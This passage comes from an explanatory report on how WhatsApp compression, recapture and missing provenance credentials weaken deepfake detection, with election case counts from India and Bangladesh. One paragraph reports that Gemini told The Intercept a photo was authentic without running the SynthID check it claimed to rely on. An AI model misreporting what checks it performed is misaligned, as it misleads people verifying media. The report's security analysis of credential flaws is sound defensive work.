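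Other apps sometimes lowered scores more than WhatsApp did. CAT-Net's score on CASIA1 fell to 0.420 when the images were sent through WhatsApp, but to 0.139 when they were sent through the Chinese app WeChat. The shared copies come from a dataset published in 2022, and WhatsApp may have changed its settings since. The programs look for edited regions, so their scores don't measure how well a detector recognises an image that AI made from scratch.

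### AI-made images after several apps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested that second task. They took 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-made images and sent each image two to six times through WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook, WeChat and four other apps. They also recaptured every image by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing a screen or a projection. They tested 17 detectors and ten general AI models. The results below cover four of the detectors and one general model, GPT-4o.

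| Detector | Fakes caught: original | After the apps | After recapture | Real images flagged: original | After the apps | After recapture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 21.1% | 21.3% | 16.9% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 11.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 7.3% | 10.0% | 23.1% |

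SAFE caught more of the original fakes than any other detector in the test, but almost none after the images had passed through the apps. In the thousand-clip example, it would go from catching all 20 fakes to catching none. Its accuracy, which a vendor could truthfully advertise, would still rise from 88% to 97% because it would wrongly flag far fewer real clips.

A detector that works on images compressed by apps may still fail on images recaptured by photographing a screen. DIRE did as well as any detector in the test on app-compressed images but missed nearly all recaptured fakes. Unusually, GPT-4o flagged almost a quarter of the recaptured real images as fake.

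These results combine eight apps, so they don't isolate WhatsApp's effect. The detectors had also trained on part of the same collection, which probably helped the best ones. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) avoids this second problem. It tested four simple detectors built on recent general-purpose vision models, without training them on the collection or on deliberately compressed copies. They caught 93% to 95% of the original fakes and about 70% of the fakes that had passed through the apps. Three of the four wrongly flagged at most 7% of the real images that had passed through the apps, but the fourth flagged 51%.

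The detector that flagged the fewest real images, averaged across the originals, the copies from the apps and the recaptures, was built on a model called DINOv3. In the thousand-clip example, at the rates measured on original images, it would catch 19 fakes and raise 48 false alarms. At the rates measured on images sent through the apps, it would catch 14 fakes and raise 20 false alarms. Its warnings would be right more often (about 42% of the time, up from 28%), but it would miss six fakes instead of one. A fact-checker could therefore trust a warning slightly more when an image has been forwarded, but should trust the absence of a warning less.

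Compression also makes people worse at recognising fakes. Li, Wang and colleagues tested 192 volunteers. Those judging images of wars, disasters, politics and similar subjects recognised 46% of the original fakes but only 23% of those that had been through the apps. In this group, 89% said they tended to assume an image was AI-made when unsure, but they accepted most of the fakes as real. After seeing a few examples, they recognised 42% of the fakes from the apps.

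### Voice notes

WhatsApp compresses voice notes with Opus, an audio codec. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated this compression in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*. They ran each of 4,000 English clips, half real and half fake, through Opus and five other codecs. They also simulated bad connections by discarding up to 20% of the packets that carry sound over a network.

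Compression alone raised the equal error rate (EER) of three detectors by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and lost packets generally made the results worse. The compression figure is more relevant to voice notes, which arrive as complete files, while lost packets mostly affect live calls. But the 5.3-point figure is an average over six codecs, so the effect of Opus could be larger or smaller.

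Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested Opus compression separately, at settings from 16 to 256 kilobits per second. Nine of their ten detectors had equal error rates below 1.3% on clean clips. Opus noticeably reduced the detectors' performance, even at 256 kilobits per second, which is far more data than speech needs to sound good. Detectors can therefore depend on details whose loss listeners wouldn't notice. The same detectors mostly performed well on clips with background noise, so a clip that sounds clean isn't necessarily easier for them to classify than a noisy one.

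Both studies used only English. A detector that already confuses real and fake Bengali speech may do even worse on a Bengali voice note, or compression may make little further difference. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running the existing IndicSynth clips and the matching real recordings through WhatsApp.

### Video

In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) trained four standard neural networks on original files from FaceForensics++, a set of videos that includes five kinds of face manipulation. They then tested the networks on copies uploaded to Facebook, YouTube and Bluesky. The networks missed substantially more fakes in the uploaded copies than in the originals, while their results on real videos stayed about the same. This was true of copies uploaded in both 2021 and 2025.

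The team left WhatsApp for future work, so these platforms are only a substitute for it. The team's main contribution is a way to imitate a platform's compression, which may be more useful to WhatsApp users than the test itself.

The method starts with a few dozen videos, each in two versions: the original and the copy that comes back from the platform. Video software has a quality setting called the constant rate factor (CRF), where a higher number means a smaller file and a worse picture. For each pair, the program re-encodes the original at the size of the platform's copy and finds

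CRF = the lowest setting from 21 to 50 at which the new file uses no more data per second than the platform's copy.

It averages these settings for each picture size and applies them to any number of other videos. The estimates became stable with about 30 videos per size. A fact-checking group with two phones could collect that many WhatsApp pairs in an afternoon, but the method has not been tried on WhatsApp, and the imitation may not be as good there.

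### Recordings of recordings

In June 2025, WITNESS's response force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Wojciak and anlen (2025) explain in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that the clip was a recording of a monitor playing CCTV footage. Re-recording the footage had removed the original's metadata and obscured the traces that detectors look for. Many detectors also analyse only faces, so they would have been little help with footage of an explosion even with the original CCTV file.

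Filming a screen creates moiré patterns, wavy bands that appear when the camera's sensor grid doesn't line up with the screen's pixel grid. *Through the Lens* (2025) found that these patterns severely disrupt deepfake detectors, often even when people can't see them, and that social-network compression worsens the disruption.

Audio degrades in a similar way, and the effect on detectors has been measured better. The leaked Evo Morales audio from Bolivia, for example, reached WITNESS's experts as a recording of another device playing it. For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) made such recordings under controlled conditions, playing real and fake speech in six European languages and re-recording it with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's EER rose from 4.7% to 18.2%.

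Almost all the extra errors were missed fakes. At a fixed threshold, the detector passed 98.3% of the real clips before re-recording and 97.7% after it. It caught between 82% and 100% of the original fakes, depending on the generator, but only 41% to 66% of the re-recorded ones. Adding artificial noise to the originals had little effect, so the problem seems to be how the room and equipment change the sound, not just the noise they add.

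Some detectors make the opposite error and label real recordings fake. Müller and colleagues note that a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 or In-the-Wild can learn to treat poor sound as a sign of fakery and then label nearly every re-recording fake. The AASIST model that ranked real Bengali phone recordings as less genuine than fakes was trained on ASVspoof 2019. This adds some support to the idea that recording quality misled it.

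Edits that people make as a file circulates can also cause false alarms. In a case from Georgia, a tool flagged a video used as evidence against protesters because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it. Wojciak and anlen report that human experts recognised these as ordinary edits.

### Training on damaged copies

Developers usually address this by training the detector on real and fake files that have been compressed in the same way, each with its original label. The detector then gains little from traces that compression destroys, so it has to rely on those that survive.

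Detectors can work very well on compressed files when developers know what damage to expect. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on clips that had been through the same six codecs and the same simulated rates of packet loss as the test clips. Compression then made almost no difference to the equal error rate (EER) of the detectors they had designed. This is a best case, because the test included no unfamiliar codec.

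For video, Montibeller and colleagues trained their networks further on 280 uploaded videos for each kind of manipulation, and the networks recovered much of their ability to detect fakes. Training on simulated uploads worked about as well as training on real ones, except for one kind of manipulation on YouTube, where the networks recovered less.

Re-recorded speech is harder for detectors. Müller and colleagues measured how each room and set of equipment changed a sound, then applied those changes to the training clips. The EER on re-recorded speech fell from 18.2% to 11.1%, which closed about half the gap to the 4.7% on the original recordings. The measurements came from the same rooms and equipment as the test, and a developer wouldn't have them for a stranger's living room in Lagos.

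Some researchers go further and try to make the detector ignore compression. Li, Tao and colleagues add a second task, guessing whether an image has been compressed, and train the network so that its internal features become less useful for that guess. They report better results than earlier methods on social-network images. But *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) tested a face detector that combined the same idea with an analysis of fine frequency patterns, and the additions did not help as expected. Although this was only one design, developers with limited money should probably try ordinary training on compressed copies first.

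### Why WhatsApp can't scan messages on its servers

A platform such as Facebook can run a detector when someone uploads a video, because its servers receive the video itself. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so its servers receive only an encrypted copy. The sender's phone compresses the file, encrypts it with a new key, and uploads it. The phone then sends the key inside a message that only the recipients' phones can open.

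WhatsApp's servers therefore handle encrypted data that a detector can't analyse. Matching it against a database of known fakes wouldn't work either, because encrypting the same video with a new key produces completely different data. Any check has to happen where someone has the unencrypted file, and there are three main options.

A detector could check a file before the sender's phone encrypts it or after the recipient's phone decrypts it. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a prototype that checks images before encryption, though for a different purpose. It recognises photographs of screens and blocks people from forwarding them, without contacting a server. The prototype was 98.9% accurate in tests. Even if it were equally accurate on ordinary photos, it would wrongly block about 11 of every 1,000. It was also a web application, but a deepfake detector would have to run on the cheap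 phones that many people in India and Nigeria use.

The privacy objection is that the phone would inspect private messages on behalf of someone other than its owner. A company or government that can make phones look for deepfakes could later make them look for political leaflets, and users would have trouble finding out. Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would check photos bound for its cloud storage against known images of child abuse, but abandoned the plan in 2022 after heavy criticism of this kind from security researchers and privacy groups. A detector that warned only the recipient would be much less intrusive, but it would still produce all the false alarms of a filter on everybody's messages.

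When a user reports a message, their phone already has the decrypted file and can send a copy to WhatsApp for checking. This leaves the encryption intact and limits checks to messages that somebody finds suspicious. But the sender and the other people in the chat haven't agreed to it, and a report may include nearby messages unrelated to the fake. The check also comes too late for people who already believed the clip.

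A user can forward a suspicious file to a fact-checking organisation's WhatsApp tipline. This is voluntary and doesn't require WhatsApp to inspect anything, but the organisation learns the user's phone number and sees whatever they send, which could be an intimate image or a recording of someone who didn't agree to it being shared. In a country where the police might seize those records, users could put themselves at risk by asking whether a protest video is real.

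A tipline's one technical advantage over an automatic check is that the people running it can ask for a better copy. WhatsApp lets users send a photo or video as a document, which skips the usual compression. That helps when the person who submitted the clip filmed it or knows who did. But most people who receive a forwarded video have only the compressed file.

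## Do provenance labels reach people who get their media through WhatsApp?

Provenance labels mostly don't reach people on WhatsApp. An AI company can attach a signed record to every picture its software makes, but WhatsApp apparently removes that record from photos sent in the usual way, and private chats have no AI label to replace it. A watermark hidden in the picture is more likely to arrive, but recipients have to use another app to check for it.

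### How software makes and checks a credential

Content Credentials follow a standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The record for each file is a manifest. For an AI-made picture, the process works like this:

1. The generator's software writes down facts about the picture, such as which company's model made it. C2PA's implementation guidance requires an entry on whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing. For new content, the entry also has to give the type of source, such as a generative AI model.
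2. The software runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different code.
3. It signs the facts and the code with the company's private key. It adds a certificate that identifies the company and sometimes a timestamp from an outside service.
4. It stores the signed manifest inside the image file, where ordinary photo viewers ignore it.
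5. Later, a checking program called a validator tests the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. It also recomputes the hash, and the picture passes only if

hash of the picture now = hash in the signed manifest.

If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest that refers to the old one.

A credential from OpenAI that passes these checks is strong evidence that the picture came from OpenAI's software, since the company has little reason to claim pictures it didn't make. A camera's credential can show that a particular camera recorded the picture, but not that the scene was real, because the camera may have been pointed at a screen showing a fake.

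### Why a missing credential means so little

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as evidence when it is present and uninformative when it is absent. It lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads as ways a file can lose its credential. According to C2PA's own security document, the standard offers no protection against complete removal. A file whose credential has been removed looks just like a file that never had one.

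Very few files have a provenance manifest to begin with. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports on its *C2PA content credentials* page that it checked 6,845 images in 2026 and found a manifest in 15 (0.22%). If real clips in the thousand-clip example had manifests at that rate and no fakes did, about two of the 980 real clips would have one. Learning that a clip had none would raise the chance that it was fake from 2% to 2.004%.

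Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that deterring people from removing credentials would mean treating files without them as suspicious. That is fair only if nearly every authentic file has credentials. Until then, a flood video filmed by a farmer in Bihar on a cheap phone would look less trustworthy than a photo from a new Leica that attaches credentials.

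### One picture's route to a family group

Suppose someone in Patna asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge. The file comes with a credential and with Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI began adding to its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

The credential may disappear when the person saves the file. The Decoder, a technology news site, tested this with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button kept the credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

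Next, the person posts the picture on Instagram. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-made files to four platforms on 21 September 2026. Instagram and X labelled the ones from OpenAI, while TikTok and YouTube did not. But a platform's label is part of the post and doesn't necessarily stay with the picture. When the team downloaded its files, most of the original marks were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own.

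Finally, a viewer saves the picture and sends it to a family group on WhatsApp. The app compresses it into a new file. GoWin Tools, an anonymous website, reports that WhatsApp's ordinary photo option strips all metadata. This is weak evidence, but it fits what researchers have found on other platforms. Even if WhatsApp copied the old manifest into the new file, the check would fail because compression changes the image data and therefore the hash.

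The family sees an ordinary photo of a collapsed bridge. If the sender had attached the original file as a document, the credential should have survived, because WhatsApp doesn't compress documents. According to Adobe's *C2PA metadata* page, recipients can also download an image with its credential intact when a business sends it through a WhatsApp message template. In both cases, someone still has to save the file and open it in a validator to see the credential.

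### Do other platforms show labels?

The larger audits covered public platforms and left out WhatsApp. The Washington Post (2025) posted one Sora video on eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month and repeated it in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues used 17 files from ten AI tools.

| Audit | Material | Result |
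|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 platform disclosed it was altered or synthetic; none kept the credential |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | From 14% labelled on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to 4 platforms | 36 labelled (61%) |

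Labelling has probably improved, though the audits used different files and platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of the 105 images in Indicator's audit in March, and 14 of the 17 files Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September.

Incompatible formats caused many of the failures in March. IPTC explains that Meta's generator marked its images with ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA manifests. Instagram seemed to read only ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only C2PA manifests. Pinterest read both, but missed Google's images because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA format.

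These tests also used files whose marks nobody had tried to remove. To see what happens with ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and elections and examined a sample by hand. Of the 43 deepfakes they identified, 14 had a platform label. The sample is small, and they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Still, people who see a fake on its original platform often get no warning, and those who receive it later on WhatsApp are even less likely to get one.

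### Watermarks as the fallback

A watermark can survive compression because it consists of many slight changes to the picture or sound itself. Decoding is a statistical test, so recognising more damaged copies means accepting more false matches.

If the watermark is a hidden 16-bit message, an unmarked file will match each bit by chance half the time, and all 16 about once in 65,536 files. Compression may flip a few bits, so a decoder that tolerates up to two errors will detect more damaged copies. But it will also match about one unmarked file in 480, or about two of the 980 real clips. A longer message would make these false alarms rarer.

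SynthID has worked on files that people had already shared widely. The Next Web reports that the watermark in a fake image of US senator Mitch McConnell survived screenshots and resharing on several platforms. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) describes how fact-checkers in Hong Kong found the watermark in a fake news report about flooding in Mexico City. The video fooled people even though the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, was visible in one corner.

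SynthID can probably survive WhatsApp's compression too, but none of these tests measured how often. Sending a few hundred watermarked pictures through WhatsApp and checking the copies would be an easy way to find out.

Recipients still have to check images themselves. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, users can upload an image to the company's chatbot, Gemini, and ask whether Google's AI made it. Gemini then combines a check for Google's SynthID watermark with its own reasoning, and it can give wrong answers. In January 2026, The Intercept asked it three times about an image from the White House. Gemini first answered that SynthID had detected AI editing, then, without running the SynthID check, that the photo was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it.

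Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, found another fault when a user uploaded several files in one chat. Gemini seemed to keep returning the result for the first file. Until Google fixes this, people checking forwarded pictures would be safer starting a new chat for each one.

### Are watermarks better than detectors for speech?

*A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares two detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, with two watermarking systems, Timbre and AudioSeal, on the same recordings. The researchers hid one 16-bit message in the real clips and another in the fakes, then tested whether each watermarking system's decoder could tell them apart. These are the equal error rates (EERs) on ASVspoof 2019.

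| Change to the recording | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Timbre | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus compression | 36.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% | 47.4% |
| DAC (neural codec) | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| WavTokenizer (neural codec) | 17.8% | 15.9% | 50.1% | 61.0% |
| Simulated room echo | 35.5% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Pitch shift | 66.1% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 47.3% |
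| Average of all 17 changes | 23.8% | 12.4% | 8.9% | 24.3% |

Compression with Opus, the codec WhatsApp uses for voice notes, made all four systems less accurate. Timbre withstood it best, but its equal error rate of 17.4% is still high. The test probably compressed audio more heavily than a normal voice note does, because half of the settings used 4 kilobits per second or less, and Opus is designed for at least 6.

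The choice of watermark matters as much as the choice between watermarks and detectors. Simulated echo didn't affect Timbre, but AudioSeal did slightly worse than chance under it. Echo is relevant because someone can play a cloned voice aloud and record it as a WhatsApp voice note. WhatsApp then creates a new file, so the clone's metadata can't survive, but a watermark like Timbre's might. The two watermarks would also perform differently if phone networks adopted neural codecs. One such codec, DAC, didn't affect Timbre but made AudioSeal's decoder mix up the two messages almost every time.

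The comparison favors watermarks in one respect, because Wu and colleagues marked every clip, real or fake. In practice, real voice notes have no watermark, and neither do clones made with software that doesn't add one. The recordings were also all in English. A watermark decoder looks for an embedded signal, so it may depend less on language than a detector does, but that would need testing on Hausa or Bengali speech.

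### Combining the three methods

In January 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies described a method called Durable Content Credentials in a joint information sheet. The generator signs a manifest, stores a copy in an online database, hides a watermark in the file and records the picture's fingerprint. If a platform strips the manifest, a validator can read an ID number from the watermark and look up the stored copy. If the watermark is also unreadable, the validator can search for a similar fingerprint.

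Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file still has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash.

WhatsApp's compression changes a photo's hash, so the photo can't meet either condition. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but Young and colleagues treat a result without a matching hash as low confidence and advise against showing it to the public. They would give such results to forensic investigators instead. Under these rules, the combination could help a fact-checker who receives the bridge picture, but the family group would still see no provenance label.

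Their caution is reasonable, because a bare "AI" label can mislead. They describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail in a real photo, then points to the AI mark as evidence that the whole photo is fake. A full manifest could show which area changed, but a watermark alone may not. Real photos with AI edits will probably become more common on WhatsApp. In October 2026, the app was asking people who shared photos whether they wanted to "Restyle with AI", according to gen-ai.news' *No, I Don't Want to Restyle My Photo With AI* (2026).

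All three methods work only if the generator applies them, and open-source generators usually don't. Commercial tools don't always apply them either. The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible logo nor the credential. Rijsbosch and colleagues' tools found no machine-readable mark in two of their 17 files.

Fingerprints can help a little with an unmarked fake, but only after a fact-checker has identified and registered it, and by then many people may have seen it.

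Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks to estimate how much AI-made material is circulating, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease. A WhatsApp tipline could count the watermarked files it receives each month. The count would miss fakes from generators that don't add watermarks, but it would give a minimum for how many AI-made files the tipline receives.

### Labels in Channels, none in private chats

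WhatsApp began testing its own AI label in August 2026, but only in Channels, where administrators broadcast updates to followers. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android*, an administrator can mark an update as "AI content", which adds a small tag that followers can see and the administrator can't remove. WhatsApp may also add the tag automatically. Some iPhone testers have the label too, and WABetaInfo notes that the label may appear only in countries that require it.

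An administrator who wants to deceive followers is unlikely to add the label, so much depends on how well automatic labelling works, and WhatsApp hasn't explained how it recognises AI content. The label also covers minor AI touch-ups, so a real photo of a protest with slightly improved lighting could get the same permanent tag as an invented one.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a similar label for private chats and groups. A channel's label would help there only if it stayed on updates that followers forward, and WABetaInfo doesn't mention whether it does.

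Google may go further and show provenance information in its own messaging app. PhoneArena reported in June 2026 that unreleased code in Google Messages would let people open a picture's details and see one of about 18 descriptions, such as "Media captured with a camera", though the feature wasn't working yet. It wouldn't help people on WhatsApp, but it shows how a messaging app could check credentials on the recipient's phone.

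WhatsApp could do something similar by having the sender's phone check the original picture before compressing it and put the result inside the encrypted message. Encryption wouldn't prevent this. Keeping a valid credential on the compressed picture would be harder, because WhatsApp would have to sign the new version and protect the signing keys on millions of phones.

False labels would remain a risk. PhoneArena reports that Meta's "Made with AI" tag appeared on real photos from a former White House photographer and a cricket team, after routine Photoshop edits had left AI-related metadata in the files.

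TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 and has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures, so it doesn't show how well any one of them works. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok was the only one of the four platforms that consistently wrote its AI labels into downloaded files. This is useful for people who get the videos elsewhere, but WhatsApp users lose that benefit if the app strips the metadata.

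### Who owns a phone that signs photos?

Credentials could also help people prove that a real recording is real, but few people have a device that signs what it records. The first consumer camera to do so, the Leica M11-P, came out in October 2023 and cost about $9,200. Young and colleagues list newer models from Nikon and Canon, and one phone, Google's Pixel 10.

The Pixel 10 went on sale in 2025 at $799 in the United States and about ₹80,000 in India. The average new smartphone in India cost somewhat under $300 that year. Some other phones add credentials to fewer kinds of images. Samsung's Galaxy S25, for instance, added them to pictures edited with its AI tools but not to ordinary photos.

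There is no good public count of how many phones in India or Africa sign their photos. All Pixel models together have made up only around 1% of Indian phone sales, so phones that sign every photo are probably well under 1% of those in use there. The share is likely even smaller in most African countries, where Tecno, Infinix and Itel sell about half of all smartphones, many for less than $200.

Free apps such as ProofMode can sign photos on cheaper Android phones, but people have to install them beforehand and remember to use them. The signatures may also be less reliable. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance, because its owner or an attacker may be able to extract the signing key. They recommend a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that keeps the key away from other software. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets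 certificates show how secure the signing device is. This is more accurate than treating all signatures alike, but it could also mark photos from cheap phones as less trustworthy.

### Can someone forge a credential?

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that even expensive devices don't yet provide reliable credentials. Their security analysis from April 2026 gives four main examples:

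- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. A photo from an old riot could then appear to be from yesterday.
- Validators don't have to check whether a manufacturer has cancelled a certificate. After someone used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still accepted the signature, while another rejected it.
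- The Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location outside the signed data. The team changed the location in a photo, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
- Credentials can expire. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered it.

They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism or legal evidence until C2PA fixes these problems. One of them, Neal Krawetz, has developed a competing system, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about their overall verdict, but less so about their specific examples.

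C2PA seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, which they had evidently made before publishing the analysis. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA also makes more limited claims than some of its promoters do. An explainer from C2PA (2025) presents credentials as an opt-in way to record a file's history.

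Most people on WhatsApp are currently safe from forged credentials because they never see credentials at all. If WhatsApp showed a "captured with a camera" label, forgery would become much more worthwhile, since a fake with that label could convince people who would have doubted an unlabelled one. WhatsApp would so need to check for cancelled certificates before showing such labels.

### When a signed photo endangers the photographer

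A photo's exact time and place can help prove that soldiers attacked a particular village, but can also help those soldiers find the photographer. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) warn that credentials can contain precise locations and details about a file's creator. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that people could lose control of personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech.

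C2PA tells developers to make credentials optional and lets people remove some sensitive details. But Kaye and Dixon caution that products may not follow this guidance. Opting out also puts people at a disadvantage if viewers or software treat unsigned photos as less trustworthy.

Some of the security flaws come from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA lets devices leave the location unsigned so that people can delete it without breaking the signature, but this also lets an attacker insert a false location. Golaszewski and colleagues propose additional signatures that would allow the location to be deleted safely. C2PA also made checking a certificate online optional, because the check can reveal to an outside server that someone is examining a file. The researchers suggest that validators download a whole list of cancelled certificates instead, which would reveal much less.

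WhatsApp's removal of metadata protects people such as activists, who can share a photo in a large group without revealing the GPS position of their home. If their phone signs photos, the safest approach is probably to post an unsigned copy in the group, keep the signed original, and give it only to a journalist or lawyer they trust if somebody calls the photo a fake.

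## What do election cases outside the West show?

In India and Bangladesh, AI fakes made up a small share of the false election claims that fact-checkers examined, although the share has grown since 2024. Experts identified many of the fakes that reached them but had more trouble confirming that real recordings were authentic. None of the evidence below measures whether the fakes changed votes.

### Fewer fakes than expected in India

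Before India's general election of April to June 2024, Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur expected Itisaar, a deepfake detector built by his department, to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes. It processed about 800 to 1,000 in three months, according to Jacob (2024) in *2024 Elections Report*.

Jacob's report covers 258 election fact-checks that BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published in English, Hindi and Bengali. Only 12 (4.7%) concerned AI-made material, and nine of those involved cloned voices. By comparison, 111 concerned old or unrelated footage that people passed off as new.

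Other counts from the same election were similar or lower. In Project Shakti, a large collaboration between Indian fact-checkers, 2% of the checked content was AI-generated, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during Elections* (2024). Kiran Garimella, who studies WhatsApp in India at Rutgers University, estimated "maybe 1%" in BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 false claims and also found that simple edits and old footage were the most common methods.

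These percentages measure slightly different things. BOOM counted its published fact-checks, while Garimella described the content his research found. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, usually because it is spreading or because readers ask about it. Still, AI fakes were a small minority in all these sources.

Vatsa attributed the low number to language. He told BOOM that most deepfake research had focused on English, and that making a good fake in Hindi or another Indian language took money and a dedicated team. The Forum on Information and Democracy also notes that the generators of the time lacked regional languages and missed cultural details.

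People also misled voters without AI. In 2023 Amit Shah, India's home minister, promised to end quotas for Muslims in the state of Telangana. Someone edited a video of this promise so that he seemed to say he would end quotas for India's lower castes and tribes, which would have alarmed far more people.

### State elections and Bangladesh

AI fakes have become more common since then. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that, across all topics, the share of BOOM's fact-checks that involved AI rose from 8.35% in 2024 to 20.5% in 2025. But elections explain little of that rise. Of the 219 AI cases in 2025, 78 were "slop", meaning low-quality filler depicting subjects such as tiger attacks and celebrities at a religious festival. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many showing military leaders making false admissions about the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

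For elections alone, the best available counts look like this.

| Election | Fact-checks by | False claims checked | AI-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, general election, 2024 | BOOM | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
| Bihar, state election, 2025 | BOOM | 77 | at least 9 | at least 12% |
| Bangladesh, general election, 2026 | Nine organisations | 528 | about 63 | about 12% |

The nine Bihar cases include only deepfakes of political leaders, so the full AI share may be higher. With so few cases, a handful more or fewer would change the percentage a lot. BOOM also checked 32 claims about Delhi's 2025 election, where misleading edits of genuine footage were a large part of the problem.

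The Bangladeshi figures come from *2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso, 2026), which combined the work of nine fact-checking organisations from 11 December 2025 to 20 February 2026 and removed duplicates. The vote was on 12 February. More than half of the false claims were graphic cards that imitated the style of news outlets, which people can make with ordinary design software.

Bangladesh bans campaigning in the 48 hours before polling, and fact-checkers recorded 95 false election claims in those two days, almost a fifth of the total. Only 11 AI fakes appeared in the same period, even counting those about politics in general. Raso suggests that people turned to short written rumours about cancellations and withdrawals because these are faster to produce than video.

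A few AI fakes appeared on election day, leaving little time to correct them before people voted. AI videos showed two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur and Samiran Dewan, withdrawing and asking voters to support a rival.

Other counts for Bangladesh differ. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) describes a study that found 72 cases, including news cards with AI-edited quotes. The Daily Star newspaper found nearly 97 AI-generated items on Facebook alone, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026). The totals depend on which platforms people searched and what they counted as AI-made, so none is a full count of the fakes in circulation.

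The largest number of AI-generated posts comes from the Indian state of Assam, which voted in April 2026. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that a study by DAHRD, a foundation based in the Netherlands, found 432 such posts on Facebook and Instagram, with more than 45 million views. Many of them attacked Gaurav Gogoi, who leads the opposition Congress party in the state. One clip showed him reciting Pakistan's national anthem.

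Not all of these posts were deepfakes in the sense used here. The study confirmed 31 deepfakes of Gogoi, according to Scroll, and some of the other material may have been caricature or open propaganda. During the same campaign, the ruling BJP shared and then deleted an AI video of its chief minister shooting at pictures of Muslim men, which he defended as symbolic. Correctly labelling such a video as AI would do little about the hatred in it. Congress's Assam unit also used AI images against the chief minister's government, The Quint reports.

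One Instagram account, Politooons, drew 88% of the views, so counting posts can give a poor idea of what people saw. View counts don't measure how many voters saw the clips either, since one person can watch many clips and many viewers may live outside Assam. Gogoi lost his seat, but Rizwan acknowledges that nobody can establish whether the AI posts contributed.

### Could checkers identify the fakes?

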